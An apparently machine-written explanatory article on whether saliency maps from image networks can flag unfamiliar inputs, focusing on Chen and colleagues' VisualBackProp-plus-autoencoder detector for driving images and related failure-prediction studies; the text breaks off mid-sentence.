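# Saliency Maps as a Signal of Unfamiliar Inputs

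## What a saliency map is and why it might reveal an unfamiliar input

A saliency map is an image-sized map of how much each part of an input image contributed to a neural network's output, according to a particular method. If a network labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", a good map is bright over the dog and dark over the lawn. Researchers devised these maps to explain single decisions of image classifiers, and since 2019 several groups have also tried using them to detect novel inputs, meaning images unlike the training data (papers also say out-of-distribution, or OOD). A trained network returns an answer for any image, including a novel one, and the answer may not show that the image is unfamiliar. If novel inputs produce unusual saliency maps, a program could check the maps and raise an alarm. A car could then slow down, or a clinic could send the image to a doctor.

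Whether this can work depends a good deal on what goes into the maps.

### From pixels to scores

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds it examples with known answers, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function that takes pixel values and returns numbers, such as a steering angle or a score for each class of object.

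Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, build that function in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks also shrink the maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and later layers repeat the process. Near the end, fully connected layers take weighted sums over all positions at once and produce the scores. A final step, the softmax, can turn the scores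 into probabilities that sum to one.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

The attribution gradient is the derivative of an output score with respect to the network's input or one of its internal feature maps. For a single pixel, it is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel got slightly brighter.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into the plainest kind of saliency map. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Close to a given image $I_0$, they replaced the complicated score $S_c$ for class $c$ with a linear approximation:

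$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ holds one number for each pixel and colour channel. The map takes the magnitude of each number and, at each pixel, keeps the largest across the colour channels. A program finds $w$ by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the pixels in a single pass. (Training uses the same machinery for a different quantity, the parameter gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights.)

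A pixel is bright in this map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. This is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score in the ordinary sense. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) draw this distinction in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, using the terms local and global attribution. Local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. Global attribution describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline, usually zero, and its simplest version multiplies the gradient by the input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. They also object to taking magnitudes, because this hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

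Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, differentiates with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Their reasoning was that deep layers capture object parts and other high-level content, while the fully connected layers after them lose track of position, so the last convolutional layer should be the best compromise. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map in that layer, $Z$ for its number of positions and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the softmax. The method first averages the gradient over all positions, which gives each feature map one weight:

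$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU drops positions whose evidence counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object. The map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the networks they mainly used, and software stretches it to the size of the image. But it is specific to the class. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM for "cat" marks only the cat, whereas pixel-level gradient pictures for the two classes look nearly the same.

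Some saliency methods don't use gradients. VisualBackProp, which the first of the driving detectors uses, instead combines a network's averaged feature maps from deep to shallow layers.

### A linear model, and a network with two switches

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is w for every x. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments that grow into a total capital C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whether an investor puts one dollar into each or puts a million into the first and borrows against the second. The plain gradient map of a linear model therefore shows only its weights. It is the same for a familiar road, the surface of the moon and television static, so no threshold on it can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

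Gradient times input, which here equals (1.05·x₁, 10·x₂), varies only because the input does. The model multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the input as a model-independent filter over the gradient. Using a more sophisticated method doesn't obviously help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model, any attribution method that meets three common requirements must give exactly gradient times input. One of these requirements is completeness, which means that the attributions must add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. A detector built on such maps would be comparing reweighted copies of the images.

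ReLU units change this, though perhaps less than one would hope. Consider a network with two of them:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

When the first unit is on it adds (2, 2) to the gradient, and when the second is on it adds (3, −3).

| Input | Units switched on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.0) | both | (5, −1) |
| (110, 100) | both | (5, −1) |
| (1.0, 1.1) | first only | (2, 2) |

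Suppose the training inputs were all close to (1.1, 1.0). The input (110, 100) is very far from them but has the same gradient, and the nearby input (1.0, 1.1) has a very different one.

The same holds for full-size networks. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the record of which units are on an activation pattern, and the network has a constant slope over all inputs that share a pattern. The score still changes within such a region, but its gradient stays fixed until some unit switches. (In a network with max-pooling, the gradient can also change when a different position wins one of the neighbourhoods.) Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that if any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays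 in one region and its gradient stops changing. Pixel values have an upper limit, so this result shows a weakness in the mechanism more than it predicts what happens with real photographs.

A gradient map can register novelty only as far as novel inputs switch on combinations of units that familiar inputs do not, and the mathematics does not guarantee that they do. Nor is a new combination unusual in itself. The bound that Patel and Montúfar cite for the expected number of regions is the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. This is enormous for an image with thousands of pixels, and two ordinary photographs of the same street probably fall in different regions. The detectors therefore need novel inputs to change the gradient more than ordinary variation does, or in a different way. Late in training, the number of regions close to the training points drops, so gradients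 there should become steadier. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns small neighbourhoods around single images and is little evidence of whether two different familiar images have similar maps.

Grad-CAM can also run into the linear problem. Some networks average their last feature maps over position and feed the results straight into a linear output layer. For these networks, Selvaraju and colleagues show that the weights $\alpha_k^c$ equal the fixed weights of the output layer, up to a constant factor. For a given class, the gradient with respect to those feature maps is therefore the same for every image, and any difference between two Grad-CAM maps comes from the feature maps alone.

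### What counts as novel

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for novelty detectors, that even the seminal papers leave "out-of-distribution" undefined. They define a source of inputs as out-of-distribution, roughly, if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training source has almost none. A photograph of a car is novel in this sense for a classifier of animals.

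Most papers work with two kinds of change, which the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats as the two general types. In semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, while in covariate shift the objects stay the same but the conditions change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a bicycle, which is not among the system's categories, and of the usual categories seen at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that even within one kind of shift, an engineer might want to clean up one input, discard another and retrain on a third.

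Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, so an ideal system would classify it without flagging it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count a photograph of a skin lesion as novel if someone has drawn on the skin in ink, even though the possible diagnoses are the same. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, want a detector to flag slightly altered versions of familiar road scenes. A detector that perfectly met one of these standards could fail another. A steering network has no list of classes, so the distinction between new objects and new conditions is less clear for driving.

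Papers also grade novelty from near to far. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near novelty, and digits, textures and scenes as far novelty. The far sets differ in both content and low-level statistics, which makes them easier to detect but also somewhat suspect as a test. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark's first version, reports that critics of early tests complained that a detector could do well just by noticing superficial differences in style between datasets. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues gave up on sorting the novel datasets by meaning and sorted them by how hard they were to detect. Because "near" there just means "hard", it can't explain why a detector fails. Anthony and colleagues doubt that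 anyone could draw a fixed boundary around novelty in advance, since doing so would already require a perfect detector.

### How to score a detector

Every detector discussed here boils an input down to one number, a novelty score $s(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{raise an alarm if } s(x) \ge \lambda$$

Two metrics summarise how well the scores separate familiar from novel inputs. AUROC (the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones at every threshold) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give 50%, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score familiar inputs as more novel. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower value is better.

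Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four novel ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The novel image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Accepting 95% of only four familiar images means accepting all four, so the threshold has to be just above 6. Two of the four novel images are then accepted as well, which makes the FPR95 50%. Both would have been rejected if the threshold didn't have to accommodate the one familiar image that scored 6. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still be of little use at the threshold where someone would have to run it.

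Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so their figures may not be comparable. Yang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the "positive" class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Neither figure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. If one camera frame in a thousand is novel and the detector accepts 95% of familiar frames, it will raise roughly fifty false alarms per thousand frames and at most one true alarm.

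### Novel, wrong, or right for a bad reason

People who say that a model "can't be trusted" on some image may mean that the image is unlike the training data, that the output is wrong, or that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. One of these can easily be true when another is false.

An image's familiarity does not determine whether a network's output is correct. The network of Simonyan and colleagues ranked the wrong class first for 39.7% of the validation images, which came from the same challenge as its training data. A driving network can still steer correctly in a town it has never seen if the lane markings are clear. Chen and colleagues say they aim to determine whether an image resembles the training data, not whether the steering output is correct.

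Reliance on the wrong part of an image is a separate problem. If most patients with enlarged hearts in a set of chest X-rays also have pacemakers, a classifier could score well by finding the pacemaker. Each new X-ray from the same hospital would be familiar, the output would usually be right, and the saliency map would highlight the pacemaker every time. A doctor looking at the map might notice the problem, but a program that only checks whether the map looks like earlier maps would not. To guard against such biases, Anthony and colleagues left X-rays with these devices out of their training data. A sensible map can also accompany an error. Selvaraju and colleagues show cases where a seemingly unreasonable prediction has a reasonable explanation.

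Researchers built saliency maps to show what a model relies on. The detectors use them to test whether an image is novel, but a passenger wants to know whether the steering angle is wrong.

### The argument and its five assumptions

There are two more obvious things to watch than a saliency map, and the case for maps starts from the weakness of both. One is the network's own confidence. Hein and colleagues prove that under a very mild condition a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class when one scales up almost any input far enough, so a rule that reads only the output cannot catch such inputs. (The caveat about pixel limits applies here too, though they cite reports of the same overconfidence on actual images.)

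A program could instead check the image itself, by learning what training images look like and flagging anything else. But Chen and colleagues argue that real road scenes contain too many details that don't matter for steering, such as the shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign. A saliency map should remove these and keep what the network uses. They expect that on a novel image the network will fail to find the features it was trained on and the map will come out garbled. *GAIA* (2023), a detector for image classifiers, relies on a similar intuition that a well-trained network's output can be clearly attributed to a familiar object, but that the attribution becomes meaningless when the object is unfamiliar.

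For this to work, at least five things have to be true.

1. The map depends on what the network learned. If a map mostly traced outlines in the image, an untrained network would give about the same one, and the detector would really be judging edges. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* notes that gradient times input has this tendency, and suggests that the problem may carry over to every method that meets its requirements.

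2. Familiar inputs give similar maps and unfamiliar inputs give different ones. The linear model breaks the second half of this, since its gradient map never changes. The first half can break on varied training data. Roads bend both ways and trees throw shadows across them, and if the familiar maps already range widely, a novel one may fit comfortably among them.

3. The comparison measure registers the difference. A person may see at once that two maps differ, but a detector needs a number. One common choice is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and to measure how badly it rebuilds a new map, either pixel by pixel or with an index such as SSIM that compares small patches. Averages can bury what matters. The maps of Chen and colleagues have 60 by 160 pixels, so an oddity that covers 100 of them makes up about 1% of the total.

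4. An unusual map goes with an untrustworthy output. This is the step from novelty to error. Chen and colleagues take it in their statement of the problem, where a novel image is one that "thus would produce" an output nobody should trust, and they grant in the same paragraph that the output may be correct anyway. How often the two go together is an empirical matter, and to settle it someone has to compare novelty scores with the model's actual errors.

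5. Nothing that matters lies in what the map leaves out. The filter that removes clouds and shop signs removes everything else the network makes no use of. Suppose a mattress lies in the lane and nothing in the network's training gave mattresses any influence on the steering angle. The lane markings on either side still light up as usual, and the map looks normal. Grad-CAM leaves out more by design, since its ReLU deletes evidence against the chosen class. There is a real tension here with the reason for using maps at all: the better a map is at dropping whatever the network ignores, the less it can show of an object that the network ought not to have ignored.

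## A saliency map compared with its reconstruction on driving images

Chen and colleagues designed their detector in response to an older one that used no saliency map. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built a robot that drove by camera. One neural network used the camera image to help avoid collisions, and a second checked whether the image was novel. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline. When the second network judged an image novel, the robot went back to driving cautiously and collected new training data, so a false alarm did little more than slow it down. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter writes that such a system can even start with no training and become familiar with more kinds of places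 as it drives.

### Rebuilding the raw image

The second network was an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code, from which the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild it. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to exploit regularities in the training images, such as a floor that is always at the bottom, and an image without those regularities should come out badly. Richter and Roy measured how badly with the mean squared error between the $K$ pixels of the image $x$ and those of its rebuilt version $y$:

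$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-y_k)^2$$

*Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (Feeney and Hughes, 2021) traces the idea to a 1995 paper by Japkowicz and colleagues.

Richter and Roy computed the error for every training image, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those values, and flagged any new image whose error was higher. This method needs no examples of novel images, but by construction it puts one training image in a hundred above the threshold. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, that rate would mean about one false alarm every three seconds, although the alarms would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike.

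Chen and colleagues attribute the method's success to the regular surroundings, and they report that Richter and Roy themselves doubted it would work on more varied images. When Chen and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on real road images, it produced blurry pictures of familiar and novel scenes alike. Blur is a particular problem for squared error. If the rebuilt image is just a local average of the original, the error at each spot is the variance of the pixels around that average, which measures the fine detail there. A leafy street would then get a higher novelty score than a bare corridor, even from an autoencoder trained on leafy streets.

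### How VisualBackProp makes the map

Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder but gave it saliency maps instead of photographs. They first train a convolutional network to predict the steering angle from an image of the road, and then extract a map from it with VisualBackProp. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed this method for debugging the steering networks of self-driving cars. It reuses the feature maps that the network has already computed on the way to its prediction:

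1. Average the feature maps of each convolutional layer, after the ReLU, so that every layer has a single map.
2. Stretch the deepest layer's averaged map to the size of the map before it. (The tool for this is a deconvolution with every weight set to 1, which spreads each value over the patch that the filter covered.)
3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
4. Stretch the product to the size of the next shallower map, multiply again, and carry on up to the size of the input image.
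5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network has only two layers and looks at a strip of four positions. The shallow layer's averaged map is (4, 1, 0, 3). The deep layer's is (0, 2), and each of its cells covers two positions, so it stretches to (0, 0, 2, 2). Multiplying the two maps position by position gives (0, 0, 0, 6), which rescales to (0, 0, 0, 1). The 4 was the shallow layer's strongest response, but it disappears because the deep layer did not respond there. The method removes clouds and shop signs in this way. It would also remove a mattress in the lane if the mattress excited the early edge filters and nothing deeper.

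Bojarski and colleagues call the method "value-based" because none of these steps takes a derivative. Unlike a gradient, feature maps can change without any unit switching on or off. But the rescaling in the last step removes some of this advantage. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every feature map, and the saliency map is unchanged after rescaling. More generally, if a novel image activates the same filters as a familiar one but only a tenth as strongly, its map looks normal. Rescaling may therefore discard useful information, since some researchers have proposed that novel images tend to produce weaker activations than familiar ones.

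Bojarski and colleagues also give a mathematical justification, which shows what the method leaves out. They treat the network as a set of pipes running from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. The contribution of a pixel $X$ is then a sum over all paths $P$ that start from it:

$$\phi(X)=\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e$$

Here $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value, $w_e$ is the weight on connection $e$, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. What VisualBackProp computes is simpler:

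$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

where $c$ is a constant. The weights have gone, apart from their effect on the activations. A weight can be negative but an activation after a ReLU cannot, so the simpler formula counts every active path in a pixel's favour. Bojarski and colleagues argue that for small filters the two formulas give similar results, and they leave a closer study of the relation to future work.

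Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer. The steering networks of Bojarski and colleagues have three more layers, the last of which produces the steering angle, and the saliency maps use none of them. If someone reversed the sign of the final layer's weights, the car would steer left wherever it used to steer right, but every saliency map would stay the same. A detector that works from these maps therefore gets information only about the convolutional layers, not about how the network turns their features into a steering angle.

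The reason to choose VisualBackProp anyway was its speed. On a laptop graphics card it took 2.0 milliseconds per map, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established alternative that gave similar-looking maps. The maps also look sensible on roads. Bojarski and colleagues show the map of one image at six points in training, with the lane markings gradually emerging. They also show two consecutive frames in which the left-hand marking disappears and the map's bright area jumps to the right-hand one. This is reasonable for a steering network, but it also shows that the map of a familiar road can change a lot within a fraction of a second.

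### The autoencoder and its similarity score

Each 60 by 160 map holds 9,600 numbers. The autoencoder passes them through three fully connected hidden layers with 64, 16 and 64 units, then through an output layer with 9,600 units. It therefore has to reconstruct each map from the 16 numbers in the middle layer.

Chen and colleagues replaced squared error with SSIM, the structural similarity index, both for training the autoencoder and for scoring new images. SSIM slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels over the two pictures and compares the patches beneath it:

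$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

The $\mu$'s are the average brightnesses of the two patches, the $\sigma^2$'s are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is high if the patches are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, unrelated patches score about 0, and a patch compared with its negative scores below 0.

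Suppose we change a patch with mean 100 and variance 400 in one of two ways. The first adds 20 to every pixel, and the second adds independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 400.

| Change | New mean | New variance | Covariance with original | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 everywhere | 120 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.98 |
| Add noise | 100 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0.67 |

Both patches have the same squared error. For the brighter patch, ignoring the constants, SSIM is (2 · 100 · 120)/(100² + 120²) = 24,000/24,400, or about 0.98, because the second factor equals 1. For the noisy patch, the first factor equals 1 and the second is (2 · 400)/(400 + 800), or two thirds. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a real photograph, in which a noisy version and a brightened version had squared errors of 91.7 and 90.6 but SSIM values of 0.64 and 0.98. They think the brightened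 version should score higher, because earlier work had found convolutional networks more robust to changes in brightness than to noise.

At test time, the program runs the steering network on a new image, extracts its saliency map, rebuilds the map, and computes the SSIM between the two versions. An image with a low SSIM counts as novel. Chen and colleagues describe the 99th-percentile rule for squared error but do not state a threshold for SSIM. The natural counterpart would flag any map that scores lower than 99% of the training maps.

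### Roads against an indoor track

The familiar images came from a public dataset of the online school Udacity, with more than 45,000 images from real drives in Mountain View, California. Chen and colleagues collected the novel images by driving a model car around an indoor racing track. They trained the steering network and the autoencoder on 80% of the Udacity images, then tested them on 500 of the remaining images and 500 from the track.

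The Udacity maps had an average SSIM of about 0.7 with their reconstructions, while the indoor maps had an average of almost 0. The detector flagged all 500 indoor images. Chen and colleagues say they got comparable results the other way round, with the indoor track as the familiar environment, but they don't show them.

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to Udacity images. The maps of the noisy images were visibly noisy too, and SSIM still separated them from the maps of clean images, but by a smaller margin than for the indoor track. Squared error did not separate noisy from clean, either on the maps or on the raw images. They attribute the smaller margin with SSIM to the network still finding some key features, such as the lane markings, in the noisy images.

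Flagging 500 out of 500 images is a strong result for this pair of datasets. If the images were independent, the detector's true miss rate on that track would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but frames from the same drive are not really independent. It is less clear how often the detector flags familiar roads, because the paper shows histograms of the scores but gives no false-alarm rate or AUROC.

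The test was also easy in that a public road in California and an indoor track for a model car differ all over the image, whereas many of the novel things a car meets on a road are small. The 11 by 11 window fits into a 60 by 160 map in 7,500 positions. A novel object of 10 by 10 pixels overlaps 400 of these, or about 5%, though it covers only 1% of the pixels. If the scores of all 400 windows fell from a typical 0.7 to 0, the average for the whole map would fall only to about 0.66. Whether this would trigger an alarm depends on how widely the scores of familiar maps vary, and a single threshold for the whole image could easily miss it.

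### How much the map contributes

Chen and colleagues conclude from their histograms that VisualBackProp is necessary to filter out irrelevant detail. They compared three combinations of input and score:

| | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | tested | not tested |
| Saliency maps | tested, better | tested, best |

With squared error, the maps clearly helped. But the detector the researchers recommend uses SSIM, and they did not try SSIM on raw images of the two datasets, which would have required only one more autoencoder. SSIM might have separated the road from the track just as well on raw images, which would make the steering network unnecessary. If it had failed, their claim would be much stronger.

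Switching from squared error to SSIM also changes two things at once, the autoencoder's training loss and the measure used to score its reconstructions. The improvement could therefore come partly from sharper reconstructions and partly from a better comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network learned. They trained a network on the indoor images with random steering angles in place of the real ones. Random angles are unrelated to the images, so the network can learn nothing useful from them and does best on new images by always predicting the average angle. They then compared its map for one image with the map from a network trained on the real angles. The map from the network trained on real angles picked out key areas such as the edge of the road, which they take as evidence that the maps reflect learned features.

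This check is well designed. Both networks learned from the same kind of images, so a method that merely traced outlines should have given similar maps for both. But the paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and it consists of one pair of pictures without a measurement. Researchers have tested other saliency methods with more systematic randomisation. The experiment also doesn't show that the detector relies on learned features to separate the road from the track. Testing that would require running the whole detector on maps from the network trained on random angles. If the indoor images still scored near 0 and the roads near 0.7, the detector would not need anything the network had learned about steering.

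### SSIM on mostly dark maps

SSIM was designed for photographs, and a saliency map is often dark apart from a few bright strokes. Its tolerance of brightness changes does not carry over to dark patches. Adding 20 to a patch with mean 100 left the first factor of the formula at 0.98, but adding 20 to a patch with mean 10 lowers it to 600/1,000, or 0.6. (A 2020 successor to this detector included a brightness test.)

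If both patches are completely blank, every mean, variance and covariance is zero and only the constants remain:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(0,0)=\frac{c_1}{c_1}\cdot\frac{c_2}{c_2}=1$$

So two blank patches count as a perfect match. Judging from the formula, a sparse map could therefore score well even when the image is unfamiliar, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. If 80% of the windows are blank in both an unfamiliar image's map and its reconstruction, and the remaining windows score 0, the average is 0.8, higher than the 0.7 that familiar roads received. A map could be that empty because the network found almost nothing to steer by, and in that case one would want an alarm.

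The indoor images evidently didn't have this problem, since their average score was close to 0 and many matching blank windows would have raised it. An autoencoder trained on road maps may well draw some road even when it gets an almost empty map. But near-blank patches can also lower the score. If the map is exactly 0 in some window and the rebuilt version is a uniform 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody could see the difference. Yet with $c_1$ = 0.0001, a common choice for that scale, the SSIM of the window is 0.0001/0.0005, or 0.2. The score on sparse maps may therefore depend heavily on how exactly the autoencoder reproduces the dark background. Separate histograms of the scores for the bright and dark parts would show whether this matters in practice.

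### Autoencoders that rebuild novel inputs well

This method assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs novel inputs poorly, but training doesn't guarantee that. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that training lowers the error on familiar inputs but doesn't constrain it on other inputs.

Suppose the training images have two pixels that are always equal, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder can store the average of the two pixels as its code and write it out twice. It would rebuild (300, 300) perfectly, even though that is far from any training image. It would turn (2.2, 1.8), which is close to a training image, into (2, 2), with a mean squared error of 0.04, so the distant input would get the lower novelty score. Switching to SSIM wouldn't help, because a perfect copy has the maximum SSIM of 1.

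Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data with zero error. For ReLU networks, they offer experiments and the intuition that such a network behaves like a linear one once no more units switch on or off.

They also found failures with images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers, and then searched the possible codes for images that the network rebuilds well. One such image has some features of the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as much, so the detector would rate the image as more normal than every training digit.

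Bouman and Heskes searched for that image deliberately, so it is little evidence of how often a camera would encounter one. They also report that the problem depends on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and that regions of suspiciously low error can vanish in one round of training and return in the next. Testing a few novel datasets is therefore unlikely to rule the problem out. The autoencoder of Chen and colleagues also has ReLUs inside and a sigmoid (a function that keeps values between 0 and 1) at the output, so it may fail in the same way. Searching for such an image would be harder with 16 numbers in the code than with two, but Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradients to guide the search.

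*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite failures in geometric terms: an autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar maps too well or familiar maps too poorly. For example, some familiar maps might show a left-hand bend and others a right-hand bend. A linear autoencoder that can rebuild both kinds can also rebuild any mixture of them, including one bend laid over the other, which is not a road. A nonlinear network can avoid this, but ordinary training on familiar examples doesn't specifically train it to. If the code is too small, the network may keep what all the familiar maps have in common and lose what distinguishes each kind of bend. Ordinary roads then get high errors and set off false alarms.

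The 0.7 average on familiar roads suggests that Chen and colleagues' detector lost a fair amount of ordinary detail. A larger code might raise that figure, but it would also let the autoencoder rebuild more things that are not roads. Yamaç and colleagues propose training the autoencoder on deliberately disturbed copies of familiar inputs and penalizing it for reproducing the disturbance. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training, so an engineer would still have to guess roughly what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

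Even a detector that ranks images well has scores that are hard to interpret. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. For example, an SSIM of 0.3 does not mean there is a 70% chance that the image is novel.

The reconstruction error also doesn't reliably show which part of an image is odd. Feeney and Hughes trained an autoencoder on the digits 0 to 4 and gave it the digits 5 to 9 as novel images. For each image, they compared the ten pixels with the largest reconstruction error to the ten pixels whose change would most affect the total error, which they found by differentiating the error with respect to the input. The two sets most often shared two pixels for novel images and four for familiar ones. The derivative may not be the right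 standard, since it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Still, someone who wanted to know why the car had raised an alarm could not simply look at where the reconstructed map was wrong.

### Unfamiliar images and steering errors

Chen and colleagues did not compare the detector's scores with steering errors. The indoor track would have been little use for this, because there is no obvious correct steering angle for a network trained on full-size roads when it is given images from a model car. The noisy Udacity images would have worked better, because each is a copy of an image with a recorded steering angle, which makes the network's error easy to compute. If the lane markings survived the noise, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the network may have steered correctly on many of these images, and an alarm would have been unnecessary. If it steered badly, the smaller gap in SSIM would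 be a weakness of the detector.

Bojarski and colleagues provide a small hint that maps and errors are related. On one sharp turn, their network got the steering wheel angle wrong by more than 20 degrees, and they connect the error with the poor visual cue that the map highlighted. But this is a single image, chosen to illustrate the point.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a chain of inaccurate steering angles matters more than any single one, so they tested their detector against crashes and cases where the car left the road. Their program, SelfOracle, tracks the reconstruction error of raw camera images over time, without a saliency map. In 72 simulated drives with changes such as darkness, rain and snow, it predicted 77% of these failures up to six seconds in advance, with false alarms 1% of the time in normal conditions.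 Simulated roads are probably more regular than real ones, and Chen and colleagues would expect raw images to work on regular roads. Even so, this result is better evidence of a useful warning than a clean separation between a road and an indoor track.

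## Predicting the steering error from the saliency map

Recordings of human driving include the driver's steering angle in each frame, so engineers can compute a steering network's error for every frame and train a second network to predict it. Such a detector estimates directly how bad the output will be, so it doesn't have to assume that an unusual map goes with a bad output. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, trained such a detector on saliency maps.

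### Predicting failures from camera images

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, had already tried to predict a driving network's failures from ordinary camera images. They suspected that such networks fail mostly in conditions like heavy traffic, complex intersections and bad weather. Their driving network predicted speed and steering angle, and they counted a failure whenever either differed too much from the human driver's. The strictest of their three definitions set the limits at 5 degrees and 2 km/h. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

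They divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. The failure predictor needed its own data because a network makes smaller errors on images it has trained on, so a predictor that learned from those errors would underestimate the errors on new images.

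In the test, a human took the wheel for a fixed share of the time, in the scenes that the predictor rated most hazardous. With 10% manual driving, this improved safety by 6.9% under the strictest definition of failure and 52.5% under the loosest, compared with handing control to the human at regular intervals. Because the share of manual driving is fixed, a predictor can't do well on this test by raising alarms all the time.

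### Learning from a weakly trained network

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used saliency maps instead of camera images. Their main model was PilotNet, a steering network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and they had 54,000 images from a single front camera. They extracted a map for each image with VisualBackProp, which its inventors had designed for this very network. For each frame they also recorded the error

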